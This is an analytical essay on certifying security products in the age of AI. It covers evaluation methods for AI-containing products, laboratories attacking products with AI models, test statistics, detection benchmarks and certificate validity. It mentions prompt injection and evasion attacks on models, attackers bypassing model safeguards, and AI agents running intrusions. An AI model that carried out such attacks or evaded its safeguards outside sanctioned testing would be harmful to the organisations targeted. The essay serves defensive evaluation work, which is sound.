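ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, presented a proposal with Serma Safety & Security, a French company. It came from a working group that ANSSI set up in 2025 with French evaluation laboratories and other organisations. ICCC's *French Proposal for Evaluating Products Integrating AI* (2026) describes a set of generic approaches that use the Common Criteria "with some extensions". The approaches do not target a particular use or level of evaluation, and ANSSI wants international approval for them.

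A generic method could serve many profiles, and laboratories that will have to use it have helped write it. But a malware detector and a face login need different error rates and must be tested against different attacks. A generic method cannot specify these, so someone would still have to write a profile for each product type. The French group's work also overlaps with 26160, and two competing sets of extensions would defeat the purpose of a common standard. ANSSI could avoid that by submitting its text to WG 3.

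CLR Labs, a French testing laboratory, has written a modular Protection Profile for systems that use machine learning. The laboratory proposes vulnerability analysis and traditional penetration testing, aimed at AI-specific assets defined in EN 18282, a draft European standard. ICCC's *Agnostic AI Protection Profile in the Era of the EU AI Act* (2026) contrasts this approach with evaluations that concentrate on exploiting the model.

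Laboratories already know how to do this kind of testing, such as trying to steal the model file or change the training data, so the profile would be quick to adopt. But evasion and prompt injection work through ordinary inputs and need no conventional break-in. If the profile's tests left out such attacks, a certificate could cover the server infrastructure but not the easiest way to attack the system. It is unclear from the abstract whether the tests include them.

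The EU's AI Act provides a legal reason to combine the two standards. A "high-risk" AI system certified under an EU cybersecurity scheme can be presumed to meet the Act's cybersecurity requirements, as far as the certificate covers them. The European Commission first has to list the scheme for this purpose.

Seira Hidano of KDDI Research, a Japanese telecommunications laboratory, gave an update on ISO/IEC 25959. *ISO/IEC NP 25959*, from the British standards body BSI, explains how the table would match attacks to risk. For an automated till that recognises groceries, an evaluator would test stickers that make an expensive item look like a cheap one, and would spend little time on changes to a digital image because a shopper cannot make them. For a self-driving car, the evaluator would assume an attacker who knows the model, its training data and its defences. The proposal would also relate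 the four levels of attack potential to the three assurance levels in EU law.

Hidano's abstract on the ICCC website also mentions language models and AI agents, although the registered scope of 25959 is image recognition. The scope allows other uses "where desired", but the factors may not transfer well, so language models probably need their own table. For example, how noticeable a change is matters much less in a log entry that only the security assistant will read than in a photograph that a guard might look at.

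The programme also included *Strategies for CC Compliance for Systems with LLMs*, by Seth Nielson of Crimson Vista. ICCC lists only the title and speaker, without describing the strategies. None of the three abstracts proposes a rule for attackers who use AI against ordinary products.

### Standards and guidance outside the Common Criteria

Some of the missing material is in documents unrelated to product certificates. In the United States, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill et al., 2025) adapts NIST's general cybersecurity framework to AI. In Europe, ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (EN 304 223, 2025) sets baseline requirements for AI systems, and CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (draft EN 18282) covers high-risk ones. *PCI SSC calls for human approval of AI agent actions* (Pogorelec, 2026) summarises guidance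 that the payment card industry's security council, PCI SSC, published in October 2026.

| Document | Status | Applies to | AI as the attacker's tool | AI as the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber AI Profile | Preliminary draft, voluntary | Organisations | Yes | Yes |
| EN 304 223 | Published European standard | Organisations that develop, supply or run AI systems | No | Yes |
| Draft EN 18282 | Draft European standard | High-risk AI systems, and the organisations responsible for them | No | Yes |
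| PCI guidance | Published, advisory | Organisations that handle payment card data | Yes | Yes |

The Cyber AI Profile has three parts. Secure covers protecting an organisation's own AI systems, Defend covers using AI for security work, and Thwart covers withstanding attackers who use AI. Megas and colleagues argue that attacks using AI differ from other attacks in their speed and scale, in how easily attackers can launch them, and in how they adapt. The Common Criteria calculation has points for time and expertise, which an evaluator can use to reflect speed and ease, but it has none for scale.

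Thwart covers an organisation's whole defence, including its staff and its plans for recovery. A company could follow all of it and still buy a firewall that nobody has tested against a language model. The profile is more useful to someone writing a Security Target's assumptions, because it describes what a well-run customer should be doing around the product.

EN 304 223 contains 13 principles in five phases, from design to disposal, and states who in the supply chain is mainly responsible for each. Some, such as identifying and protecting assets, could become product requirements, but others, such as "raise awareness of AI security threats and risks", could not, because a laboratory cannot check for them in a finished product. ETSI's companion document, TS 104 216, covers conformity assessment. References in a standard can easily go out of date. The September 2025 draft of EN 304 223 cited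 the 2023 edition of NIST's taxonomy, six months after NIST had published the 2025 edition.

Draft EN 18282 comes closest to what a laboratory needs. It covers poisoning, evasion, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model, and CEN-CENELEC promises "objective criteria" for deciding whether a protection is good enough. The standard is voluntary, but if the European Commission cites the finished version in the EU's Official Journal, developers who follow it will be presumed to meet the corresponding part of the AI Act.

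But many security products may fall outside it. "High-risk" is a legal category for uses such as screening job applicants or controlling critical infrastructure, and under the Act's recitals, components used solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components of that infrastructure. The developer of a malware detector could still borrow the criteria, as CLR Labs did with the definitions of assets.

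To speed up work on AI standards, the European standards bodies' technical board decided in October 2025 that important drafts from the AI committee could skip the final formal vote if the public consultation vote was positive, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). It also asked the committee to have small groups of active experts finish the drafts, which gives people outside those groups less chance to object to late changes. The board had already postponed new proposals that did not directly serve the EU's request for standards to support the AI Act, so a proposal about attackers who use AI against ordinary firewalls would probably have had to wait.

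PCI's guidance covers both of the cases that 26160 separates, but it is only advice, and PCI's existing requirements take precedence. It recommends that organisations avoid combining access to sensitive data, contact with the outside world and unrestricted text from untrusted sources in one AI system. The security assistant could easily have all three. If a task needs all three, PCI suggests dividing the work among agents with different permissions. It also recommends enforcing the limits with controls outside the model, such as network isolation. An organisation can follow this advice only if the product lets it set those permissions, so a Protection Profile could make that ability a functional requirement.

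### Should a requirement mention AI at all?

To help a requirement last, an author can describe the harm and leave out the technology, as the firewall module does in T.NETWORK_ACCESS. Megas and colleagues similarly leave "AI" undefined so that the Cyber AI Profile stays useful as the field changes. Names can also change for political reasons, as the title of NIST's overlay project did.

Nobody can check a requirement to "resist AI-enabled attacks" against an incident in which the attacker's tools are unknown. Neutral wording avoids this problem and also keeps email filters aimed at fraud rather than AI-written text.

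But neutral wording can also let people carry on as before. For some outcomes in the Thwart part of the Cyber AI Profile, the draft advice is simply "standard cybersecurity practices apply". Participants in an April 2026 discussion spent part of it on what that phrase means, according to NIST's *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026). One sample entry covers managing the identities and passwords of users and devices. NIST says it included the entry because AI will make these easier for attackers to obtain, but it doesn't explain what readers should do differently.

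The same slides include an option to label each entry by how far its AI considerations differ from traditional ones. In the sample, the password entry is labeled "Substantial" but still advises standard practice. The labels may only be placeholders, but they don't separate how much AI changes the threat from how much it changes the right protection, even though AI can make a threat much worse without changing the protection needed.

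Chip evaluation provides the best evidence that standards should name the technology in at least one place. ENISA's catalogue of attacks names machine learning, so smart card evaluators have to consider it. If the catalogue had listed only "statistical analysis of power use", a laboratory could have kept to its older methods and reported that the card was secure. A certification body that wants firewall evaluators to use a language model will also have to state that explicitly.

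Products that contain AI also need dedicated wording in the functional requirements. An evaluator cannot tell from "The product shall detect malware" how to treat a detector that misclassifies some files every day and learns from files that strangers submit. The wording can name the relevant property instead of using the label "AI". "A component whose behaviour depends on training data" covers both a decision tree and a language model, and will still make sense if the industry stops calling either of them AI. NIST expects the controls for AI systems to be largely similar to those for other software, so the dedicated part can be short.

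A practical way to check a draft requirement is to delete the word "AI" and see whether the product or the evaluator would do anything differently. "The firewall shall drop packets that no rule permits, including packets sent by AI" would require the same behavior without its mention of AI, but an instruction to search the firewall's software with an AI tool would lose its purpose.

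## What can a test prove, and how long does a certificate hold?

Suppose a laboratory attacks a product 300 times with an AI system and every attempt fails. If each attempt has the same independent probability *p* of success, the chance that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting that chance to 5 percent and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper bound, the highest success rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

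*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup> ≈ 3/*n*

For 300 attempts the bound is about 1 percent. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, an attacker who tries 100 times will succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63 percent. With 300 attempts, the number the laboratory made, the probability is 95 percent.

These are the worst cases consistent with the test results, and the true success rate may be far lower. But someone who considered every success rate equally likely before the test would still estimate about a 50% chance that the attacker succeeds at least once in another 300 attempts.

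To show with 95 percent confidence that an attacker's overall chance of success is below 5 percent, the laboratory must run about 58 attempts, all of which fail, for each attempt the attacker can make. If an outsider can send a security assistant 1,000 log entries, the laboratory needs about 58,000 attempts, which it could automate. Attacks on whole networks are more expensive to test. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run on AISI's hardest range cost $168, so meeting the same standard for an attacker who can try 100 times would cost nearly $1 million.

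### Why an adaptive attacker breaks the calculation

The formula assumes that the attempts are independent. Suppose the 300 attempts are ten ideas, each reworded 30 times, and all the versions of an idea succeed or fail together. The laboratory then has ten independent results, and the upper bound rises from 1 percent to 26 percent.

It also assumes that the attacker's attempts resemble the laboratory's. Suppose a firewall fails only when one four-byte field in a packet has a particular value. A laboratory that sends 300 million packets with random values has about a 7 percent chance of triggering the failure. An attacker who finds the error in the code needs one packet, and the same packet will work every time.

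Attackers also learn from their failures, so their hundredth attempt may be much better than their first. For some of the defences that Nasr and colleagues tested, a correct upper bound for fixed attacks would have been useless for predicting the results of adaptive ones.

A laboratory can partly solve this by counting whole campaigns instead of single attempts. In each campaign, the AI system starts with no memory of earlier ones and has a fixed budget, but no limit on how often it can adapt. If 30 campaigns all fail, the upper bound on the success rate is 9.5 percent per campaign. That is higher than 1 percent, but a campaign is closer to a real attack. The bound still applies only to attackers with a similar model, budget and method.

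### Would two laboratories reach the same verdict?

AI systems can give different results each time they run. Suppose a model finds a flaw in a firewall in 30 percent of runs. If two laboratories each run it once, there is a 42 percent chance that only one of them finds the flaw. With ten runs each, that chance falls to about 5 percent. But if the model finds the flaw in just 5 percent of runs, the chance is still 48 percent with ten runs each.

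Certification depends on laboratories reaching the same results. Marc Le Guin of TÜV Informationstechnik (TÜViT), a German company that runs an evaluation laboratory, was scheduled to speak at the Rome conference about the company's successes and failures with AI tools and how it keeps its results reproducible. The abstract, *Real-World Applications of AI in Common Criteria* (ICCC, 2026), mentions the standard's "high demands on reproducibility" but gives no results.

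The problem mainly affects products that pass. When a laboratory finds a working exploit, another laboratory can run the exploit without any AI and see whether it works. When a laboratory finds nothing, the other has only the description of the search to go on. Besides the model, the computing budget, the number of runs and any human help, a test should therefore fix, and the report should record:

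- the model's exact version, and whether its safeguards were on,
- the instructions and tools that the laboratory gave it,
- the time limit,
- what the model could see, such as source code or design documents,
- what counts as a successful attack.

Anthropic expects the software that attackers build around a model to set them apart, because it lets them chain the stages of an attack together. Two laboratories testing with the same model but different software could therefore get very different results.

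Keeping the same version of a model is difficult when another company hosts it, because that company can change or withdraw it. A laboratory can store an open-weight model and rerun it years later, but such models have trailed the best closed ones. The laboratory could use a stored model to compare products and the strongest available model to find flaws.

Two searches can also help estimate how many flaws both missed. Suppose one laboratory finds ten flaws and another finds eight, with four in common. The first laboratory found half of the second's flaws, so it probably found about half of all the flaws, which suggests a total of 20. Together they found 14, so about six remain.

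This estimate works only if the searches are independent. If both laboratories use the same model, they will tend to find the same flaws. With seven flaws in common instead of four, the estimated total would be 11.4. The laboratories would have found 11 and might wrongly conclude that almost none were left, because both had missed the same flaws.

### When the attacker has a better model

Kovacs (2026) reports in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that two OpenAI models newer than GPT-5.6 Sol beat AISI's hardest range. A laboratory that had tested the range with GPT-5.6 Sol alone would have reported that every attack failed. More runs might not have helped, because repeating an attack does not get a model past a necessary step it cannot carry out.

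A laboratory can compensate by giving its model advantages that attackers lack, such as source code, valid passwords or a version of the product with some protections switched off. To measure how much these advantages help, it could plant flaws in a copy of the product and compare two models. If last year's model with the source code finds as many flaws as this year's model without it, the source code makes up for roughly a year of model progress on that kind of product. The laboratory would need to repeat the comparison, because the next year's progress may be larger.

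The laboratory may also need the developer's permission to use a model with its safeguards turned off. Those safeguards could stop the laboratory from completing an attack, but not a criminal who has bypassed them. If the developer keeps them on, the laboratory should state this in its report, because a model's refusal to carry out an attack is not evidence that the product is secure.

### What laboratories gain and what they risk

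The best argument for using AI in evaluations comes from penetration testing. A tester writing for SANS, a security training organisation, describes giving an AI agent a system's source code. The agent looks for flaws and weeds out false positives, then writes exploits and launches them under human supervision. The tester's team commonly finds five critical flaws on the first day in systems that a skilled person had tested a year earlier.

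That result is striking, but the team was describing its own method and did not say how many systems it tested. Some of the flaws may have appeared during the year, and access to the source code may explain part of the improvement. A fair comparison would give a person and an AI agent the same version of each system and the same access to it.

Laboratories may have to use AI because developers already do. Gaetano Cavarretta and Massimiliano Orazi of Italy's National Cybersecurity Agency (ACN) argue in *A New Way (Undiscovered) to Evaluate, Certify and Maintain Products* (ICCC, 2026) that AI-assisted development is making products too complex for people to analyse with the resources of a normal evaluation.

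The ICCC panel on AI in evaluation named three risks: data protection, unreliable analysis and a loss of skill among evaluators.

#### Confidential design data

Developers give laboratories source code and design documents that few other people may see. If an evaluator sends them to a model hosted by another company, that company receives them too. A leak could also lower the rating of attacks on the product, because the general calculation adds seven points when an attacker has to obtain sensitive information, and those points would no longer apply.

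Running the model on the laboratory's own computers avoids this. ICCC's programme included a talk on using local language models in certification and one from Qualcomm on using cloud services and language models securely where engineers design high-assurance products. But a laboratory limited to local models will usually have a weaker model than the best-equipped attackers. Developers could agree to a hosted model for the parts of the product that attackers can obtain anyway, such as software that every customer receives, and insist on a local one for the rest.

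#### Unreliable findings

False alarms waste time, but an evaluator can settle most of them by asking for a working exploit. False reassurance is harder to catch. If a model wrongly reports that 400 pages of design documents are consistent, the evaluator has no exploit to run and no obvious reason to check. The laboratory could test the model by inserting a few contradictions into a copy of the documents and seeing whether it finds them, just as the laboratory would plant flaws in code.

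#### Loss of skill

Evaluators who have stopped looking for flaws by hand will find it harder to notice what the model missed. This would be especially harmful with new kinds of attack, for which the model may have few training examples. Certification bodies could require evaluators to pass regular practical tests without AI. This rule could go in the shared competency framework for evaluators and certifiers, on which the ICCC programme included an update from Singapore.

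### Comparative tests of detection products

Common Criteria certificates do not rank products, so buyers who want to know which one detects attacks best usually rely on comparative tests, in which a testing organisation runs the same attacks against each product. Most of the products tested are endpoint detection and response tools, which watch computers for signs of an intrusion and try to stop it.

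The best-known test is ATT&CK Evaluations, run by MITRE, the American non-profit behind the ATT&CK catalogue of attack techniques. According to Trifiletti's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations*, MITRE's staff choose a real group of attackers, study public reports about its methods, rebuild its tools and carry out a complete attack on a simulated company. Vendors volunteer their products, and MITRE publishes the results without ranking them.

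Participation in MITRE's evaluation fell from about 30 vendors in 2023 to 19 in 2024 and 11 in 2025, and Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks publicly withdrew before the 2025 round. Techzine's *Why did so many security vendors abandon MITRE's stresstest?* (2025) describes the evaluation as an open-book test, because vendors know in advance which group MITRE will imitate and can adjust their products during the test. In 2024, MITRE added harmless activity to make the test more realistic, and some vendors responded with settings that no security team could work with, because they raised alerts about nearly everything.

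Average detection rose from around 75 percent in 2022 to close to 100 percent in 2025. Part of that rise may be due to which vendors stayed. Suppose a third of the vendors detect 95 percent of attack steps and the rest detect 45 percent, for an average of 62 percent. If all the weaker vendors leave, the average rises to 95 percent without any product improving. Some strong vendors also left, so the high scores do not show that the remaining 11 were the best.

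In *Beyond Evaluation*, Shen (2025) found that the published results were too coarse to show how good the alerts were or when they came. Shen reconstructed each attack as a graph so that buyers could see how far an attacker got before a product intervened. Shen also found that the attack scenarios were few and rigid.

MITRE has started to respond. MITRE (2025) gave more weight to blocking attacks and to useful alerts, and tested attacks inside cloud services for the first time. In *RSAC Conference 2026* (2026), the MITRE Center for Threat-Informed Defense promises a unified scoring framework and "no vendor-controlled results" for 2026.

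#### SE Labs' PIVOT

SE Labs, a British testing company, announced a rival programme called PIVOT in September 2026. According to Poireault's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program* (2026), SE Labs' hackers began testing products in July and were due to finish in October, with results due in January 2027. Broadcom, CrowdStrike, Fortinet, Palo Alto Networks and Sophos are taking part.

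SE Labs' *PIVOT* addresses several of the complaints about MITRE's test. It keeps the names of the imitated groups secret until testing ends. In the pilot, vendors could install only the updates that all customers receive, and the testers checked for false alarms, according to SE Labs' *Inside the PIVOT Pilot*. The public test follows the same method. Analysts from Gartner and Forrester will examine the evidence before publication.

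| | MITRE, 2025 round | PIVOT |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers imitated | Scattered Spider, a criminal group, and Mustang Panda, a Chinese state group | Known groups, kept secret until testing ends |
| Changes by vendors during the test | Allowed | Standard updates only |
| Published results | Results for each product, without a ranking | A comparison of products |
| Attackers who use AI | Not in the published description | Not in the published description |

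Simon Edwards, SE Labs' chief executive, cited attacks by autonomous AI agents and "machine-speed threats" as reasons for the new test, PIVOT. But human hackers carry out the test's attacks, which are based on the methods of known groups. If one of those groups uses AI, the testers may copy its techniques without matching its speed.

The omission may often not matter. AI agents mostly use techniques that people already used, and Britain's NCSC considers the agents noisy, so a product that detects those techniques should often detect the agents too. But in a spying campaign that Anthropic says it disrupted in November 2025, the attackers used no more techniques than medium-risk groups do, according to the company. Anthropic still gave the campaign its highest risk score because an AI agent coordinated the attack. The ATT&CK catalogue does not yet have entries for an agent that runs an attack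 by itself and changes course in real time.

A test could replace the human attacker with an AI agent and let it try another route whenever the product blocks it. Testers would record how long the security team had between the first useful alert and serious damage. A product that raises an alert but leaves the response to an analyst might do well against human attackers and badly against an agent that finishes in an hour.

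An agent takes a different route each time, so two products would not face the same attack. If one product stops 80 percent of attacks and another 70 percent, testers would need about 290 runs per product for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. At $168 a run, that is about $49,000 per product in model costs alone. Repeating a fixed attack is much cheaper, but Yin (2026), in *Autonomous Threat Emulation and Detection Using Agentic AI*, warns that static tests quickly become obsolete. Testers could rank products with fixed attacks and use fewer agent runs to look for serious failures.

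### A patch can reveal the flaw it fixes

A certificate covers one version of a product as the laboratory saw it on one date. In *Security certification is a snapshot, and buyers read too much into it*, Zorz (2026) interviews Mariia Bakhtina of Masaryk University, whose team matched publicly known vulnerabilities to certified products. Excluding smart cards, about six in ten of those vulnerabilities were disclosed after the certification date, so a search of public records on the day of certification misses most of the flaws that eventually become public. The figure does not measure the share of certified products that had a vulnerability, and a match does not prove that the flaw affected the configuration the laboratory tested.

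Developers usually respond to a newly discovered flaw with a patch. ACN's Cavarretta and Orazi argue in their ICCC abstract that patching has become less effective because attackers can use AI to compare the old and new versions within minutes. If a patch adds a length check to one function, the attacker learns that the old version accepts overlong input and can write an exploit to use against customers who have not installed the patch. The attacker can also look for the same mistake elsewhere in the product, where the developer may have missed it.

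People compared patches long before language models existed, but the models make the analysis faster. Suppose it used to take three days and now takes ten minutes. A customer who installs patches after 30 days used to be exposed for 27 days and is now exposed for almost 30. For a customer who installs them after four days, exposure rises from one day to almost four. Faster analysis therefore increases exposure proportionally more for customers who patch quickly, and it reduces the relative advantage of patching within days instead of weeks.

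The abstract contains no measurements to support "minutes", and the time will vary between a small script and a large program that the developer deliberately made hard to read. The comparison is also irrelevant when attackers exploit a flaw before its patch exists.

Certification can lengthen the delay. If a buyer's rules require the certified version, the buyer must either leave the flaw unpatched or install the patch and lose the certificate's assurance.

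### Five ways to keep a certificate useful

Cavarretta and Orazi's abstract names the risks without proposing a remedy. Schemes already have several, and each catches a different problem.

| Remedy | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Reassessment | An unchanged product that stronger attackers can now break | Flaws that become known between reassessments |
| Monitoring | Newly published flaws in the product or its components | Flaws that nobody has published |
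| Evaluated patch process | A vendor that handles flaws slowly or carelessly | A mistake in a particular patch |
| Vulnerability duties | Flaws that the vendor learns about | Flaws that the vendor does not hear of or rates too leniently |
| Shorter validity | Certificates that nobody has checked for years | Anything that changes before the certificate expires |

#### Reassessment

In a reassessment, the laboratory repeats the vulnerability analysis with current tools. This is the only one of the five remedies that directly tests whether a better AI model has made an old weakness exploitable.

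Reassessment costs small vendors more per unit. If it costs $50,000, a vendor that sells 50,000 firewalls a year must add $1 to the price of each, while one that sells 500 must add $100. A certification body could reduce this cost by ordering reassessments only after a real change in attackers' abilities, for example when a new model finds many more planted flaws in a set of reference products. It could also run the first AI search itself on all products of one type and involve a laboratory only if the search finds something.

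Reassessment fits mutual recognition fairly well because the result can be an ordinary certificate with a newer date. Recognition becomes awkward if a country's laboratories test with an AI model that other countries cannot get. Foreign certification bodies could check any exploit the model found, but they would have to take a passing result on trust.

#### Monitoring after certification

A certification body can compare a product's component list with new vulnerability records and contact the vendor about any match. Canada's scheme appears to do some form of this, judging by the ICCC programme talk "Little Brother Is Watching—Post Certification Monitoring in Canada".

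If the certification body does the searching, monitoring takes vendors little work beyond keeping the component list accurate. But false matches can be a burden. A small vendor whose firewall uses Linux might have had to check more than a thousand kernel flaws in October 2026 alone, most of them probably in parts of Linux that the firewall does not use. A component list that records which parts of Linux the product includes would remove many of these false matches.

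The certificate itself stays the same, so other countries can keep recognising it. But if Canada withdrew a certificate after finding a flaw, buyers elsewhere would need to hear about it quickly. Bakhtina points out that a certification document cannot show whether the certificate is still active, so buyers have to check that separately.

#### An evaluated patch process

The laboratory can evaluate how a vendor makes patches instead of evaluating every patch. ISO/IEC TS 9569 (ISO, 2023), an extension to the Common Criteria, sets requirements for this. The laboratory examines the original product and the vendor's patching process, but does not test the patched product.

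According to ISO's draft specification *1st DTS 9569 Patch Management* (2022), the Common Criteria had no method for evaluating only what a patch changed, and vendors had mostly avoided the effort of recertifying patched products. The draft adds a family of assurance requirements called ALC_PAM. Its examples cover how the vendor monitors and assesses flaws, when it releases patches and how it checks that it follows its own rules. It also includes a template for a report on whether a change affects security.

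This best fits the problem that ACN's officials describe, because the vendor can release a patch without waiting for a laboratory. It would also suit a malware detector that retrains every night, since no laboratory could evaluate a new model each day. But a hurried patch can add a flaw, and nobody outside the company has to look at it before customers install it. A certification body could have a laboratory test a random sample of patches after release.

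Whether a small vendor saves work by having its patching process evaluated, instead of each patch, depends on how many patches it releases. If evaluating the process takes 40 days of laboratory work and evaluating a single patch takes ten, the vendor breaks even after four patches. A vendor that patches twice a year would need two years to break even, but AI is finding flaws faster, so more vendors will probably reach four patches quickly.

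Mutual recognition of patched products is unresolved, because ISO lists options for giving them credit but leaves the choice to certification schemes and recognition agreements. One country could therefore treat a patched firewall as certified while another accepted only the original version. According to the ICCC programme, BSI and the laboratory secuvera were due to report on their experience with the method at the Rome conference.

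#### EUCC's vulnerability duties

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2025) makes vendors responsible for a product after certification. A vendor that learns of a possible vulnerability in a certified product must record it and analyse its effect. Where relevant, the analysis must calculate the attack potential and compare it with the AVA_VAN level on the certificate. If the flaw is likely to affect the product's conformity, the vendor must report it to the certification body and propose a remedy.

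Attackers' use of AI can change the result of this calculation. A vendor might conclude that its certificate still holds if it assumes an expert working by hand, but not if it assumes a proficient attacker with AI. Vendors have an interest in a high score, so the certification body should tell them which AI tools to assume. It should also decide whether vendors must recalculate the scores of old flaws when a much better model appears. Otherwise a vendor could wait to recalculate until someone reports a new flaw.

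These duties require staff who can analyse a flaw at short notice, which a company with five engineers may not have. It could pay a laboratory for each analysis, but the total cost is hard to predict because the number of flaws is. A shared analysis for common components would help, since many small vendors use the same cryptographic library and would otherwise pay separately for almost the same work.

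The duties come with an EUCC certificate. A certificate from a scheme outside the EU may show the same AVA_VAN level without them, so buyers comparing the two should ask what each vendor has to do after certification. The rules are still changing. In December 2025, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* amended the provisions on assurance continuity, which cover how a certificate stays valid when the product or its threats change.

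#### Shorter validity

An EUCC certificate can normally last up to five years. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of the tasks AI systems can complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would grow about 7,000-fold in five years. At AISI's slower estimate from November 2025, it would grow about 180-fold. Neither extrapolation is reliable over five years, but it is unreasonable to issue a five-year certificate on the assumption that attackers' abilities will stay the same.

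A one-year limit would force regular checks, but it would be the most expensive remedy for small vendors. If an evaluation takes eight months, a vendor that wants to avoid a gap in certification has to start the next one four months after receiving its certificate. Some vendors would give up on certification, and buyers would then know less about their products. Germany's BSI runs a fixed-time certification scheme, and fixing the laboratory time at least makes the cost easier to predict.

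Shorter validity periods also create problems for mutual recognition unless all the schemes adopt them together. If one country's certificates last a year and another's last five, and each country recognises the other's, vendors will get certified in the second.

A less disruptive option is to put two dates on the certificate. The first would apply to the design review and functional tests, which stay valid as long as the product and its requirements do not change. The second would be the date a laboratory last attacked the product, listed with the tools it used. A buyer could then see that a firewall certified in 2026 was last attacked with an AI model from 2026, and decide whether that was recent enough.
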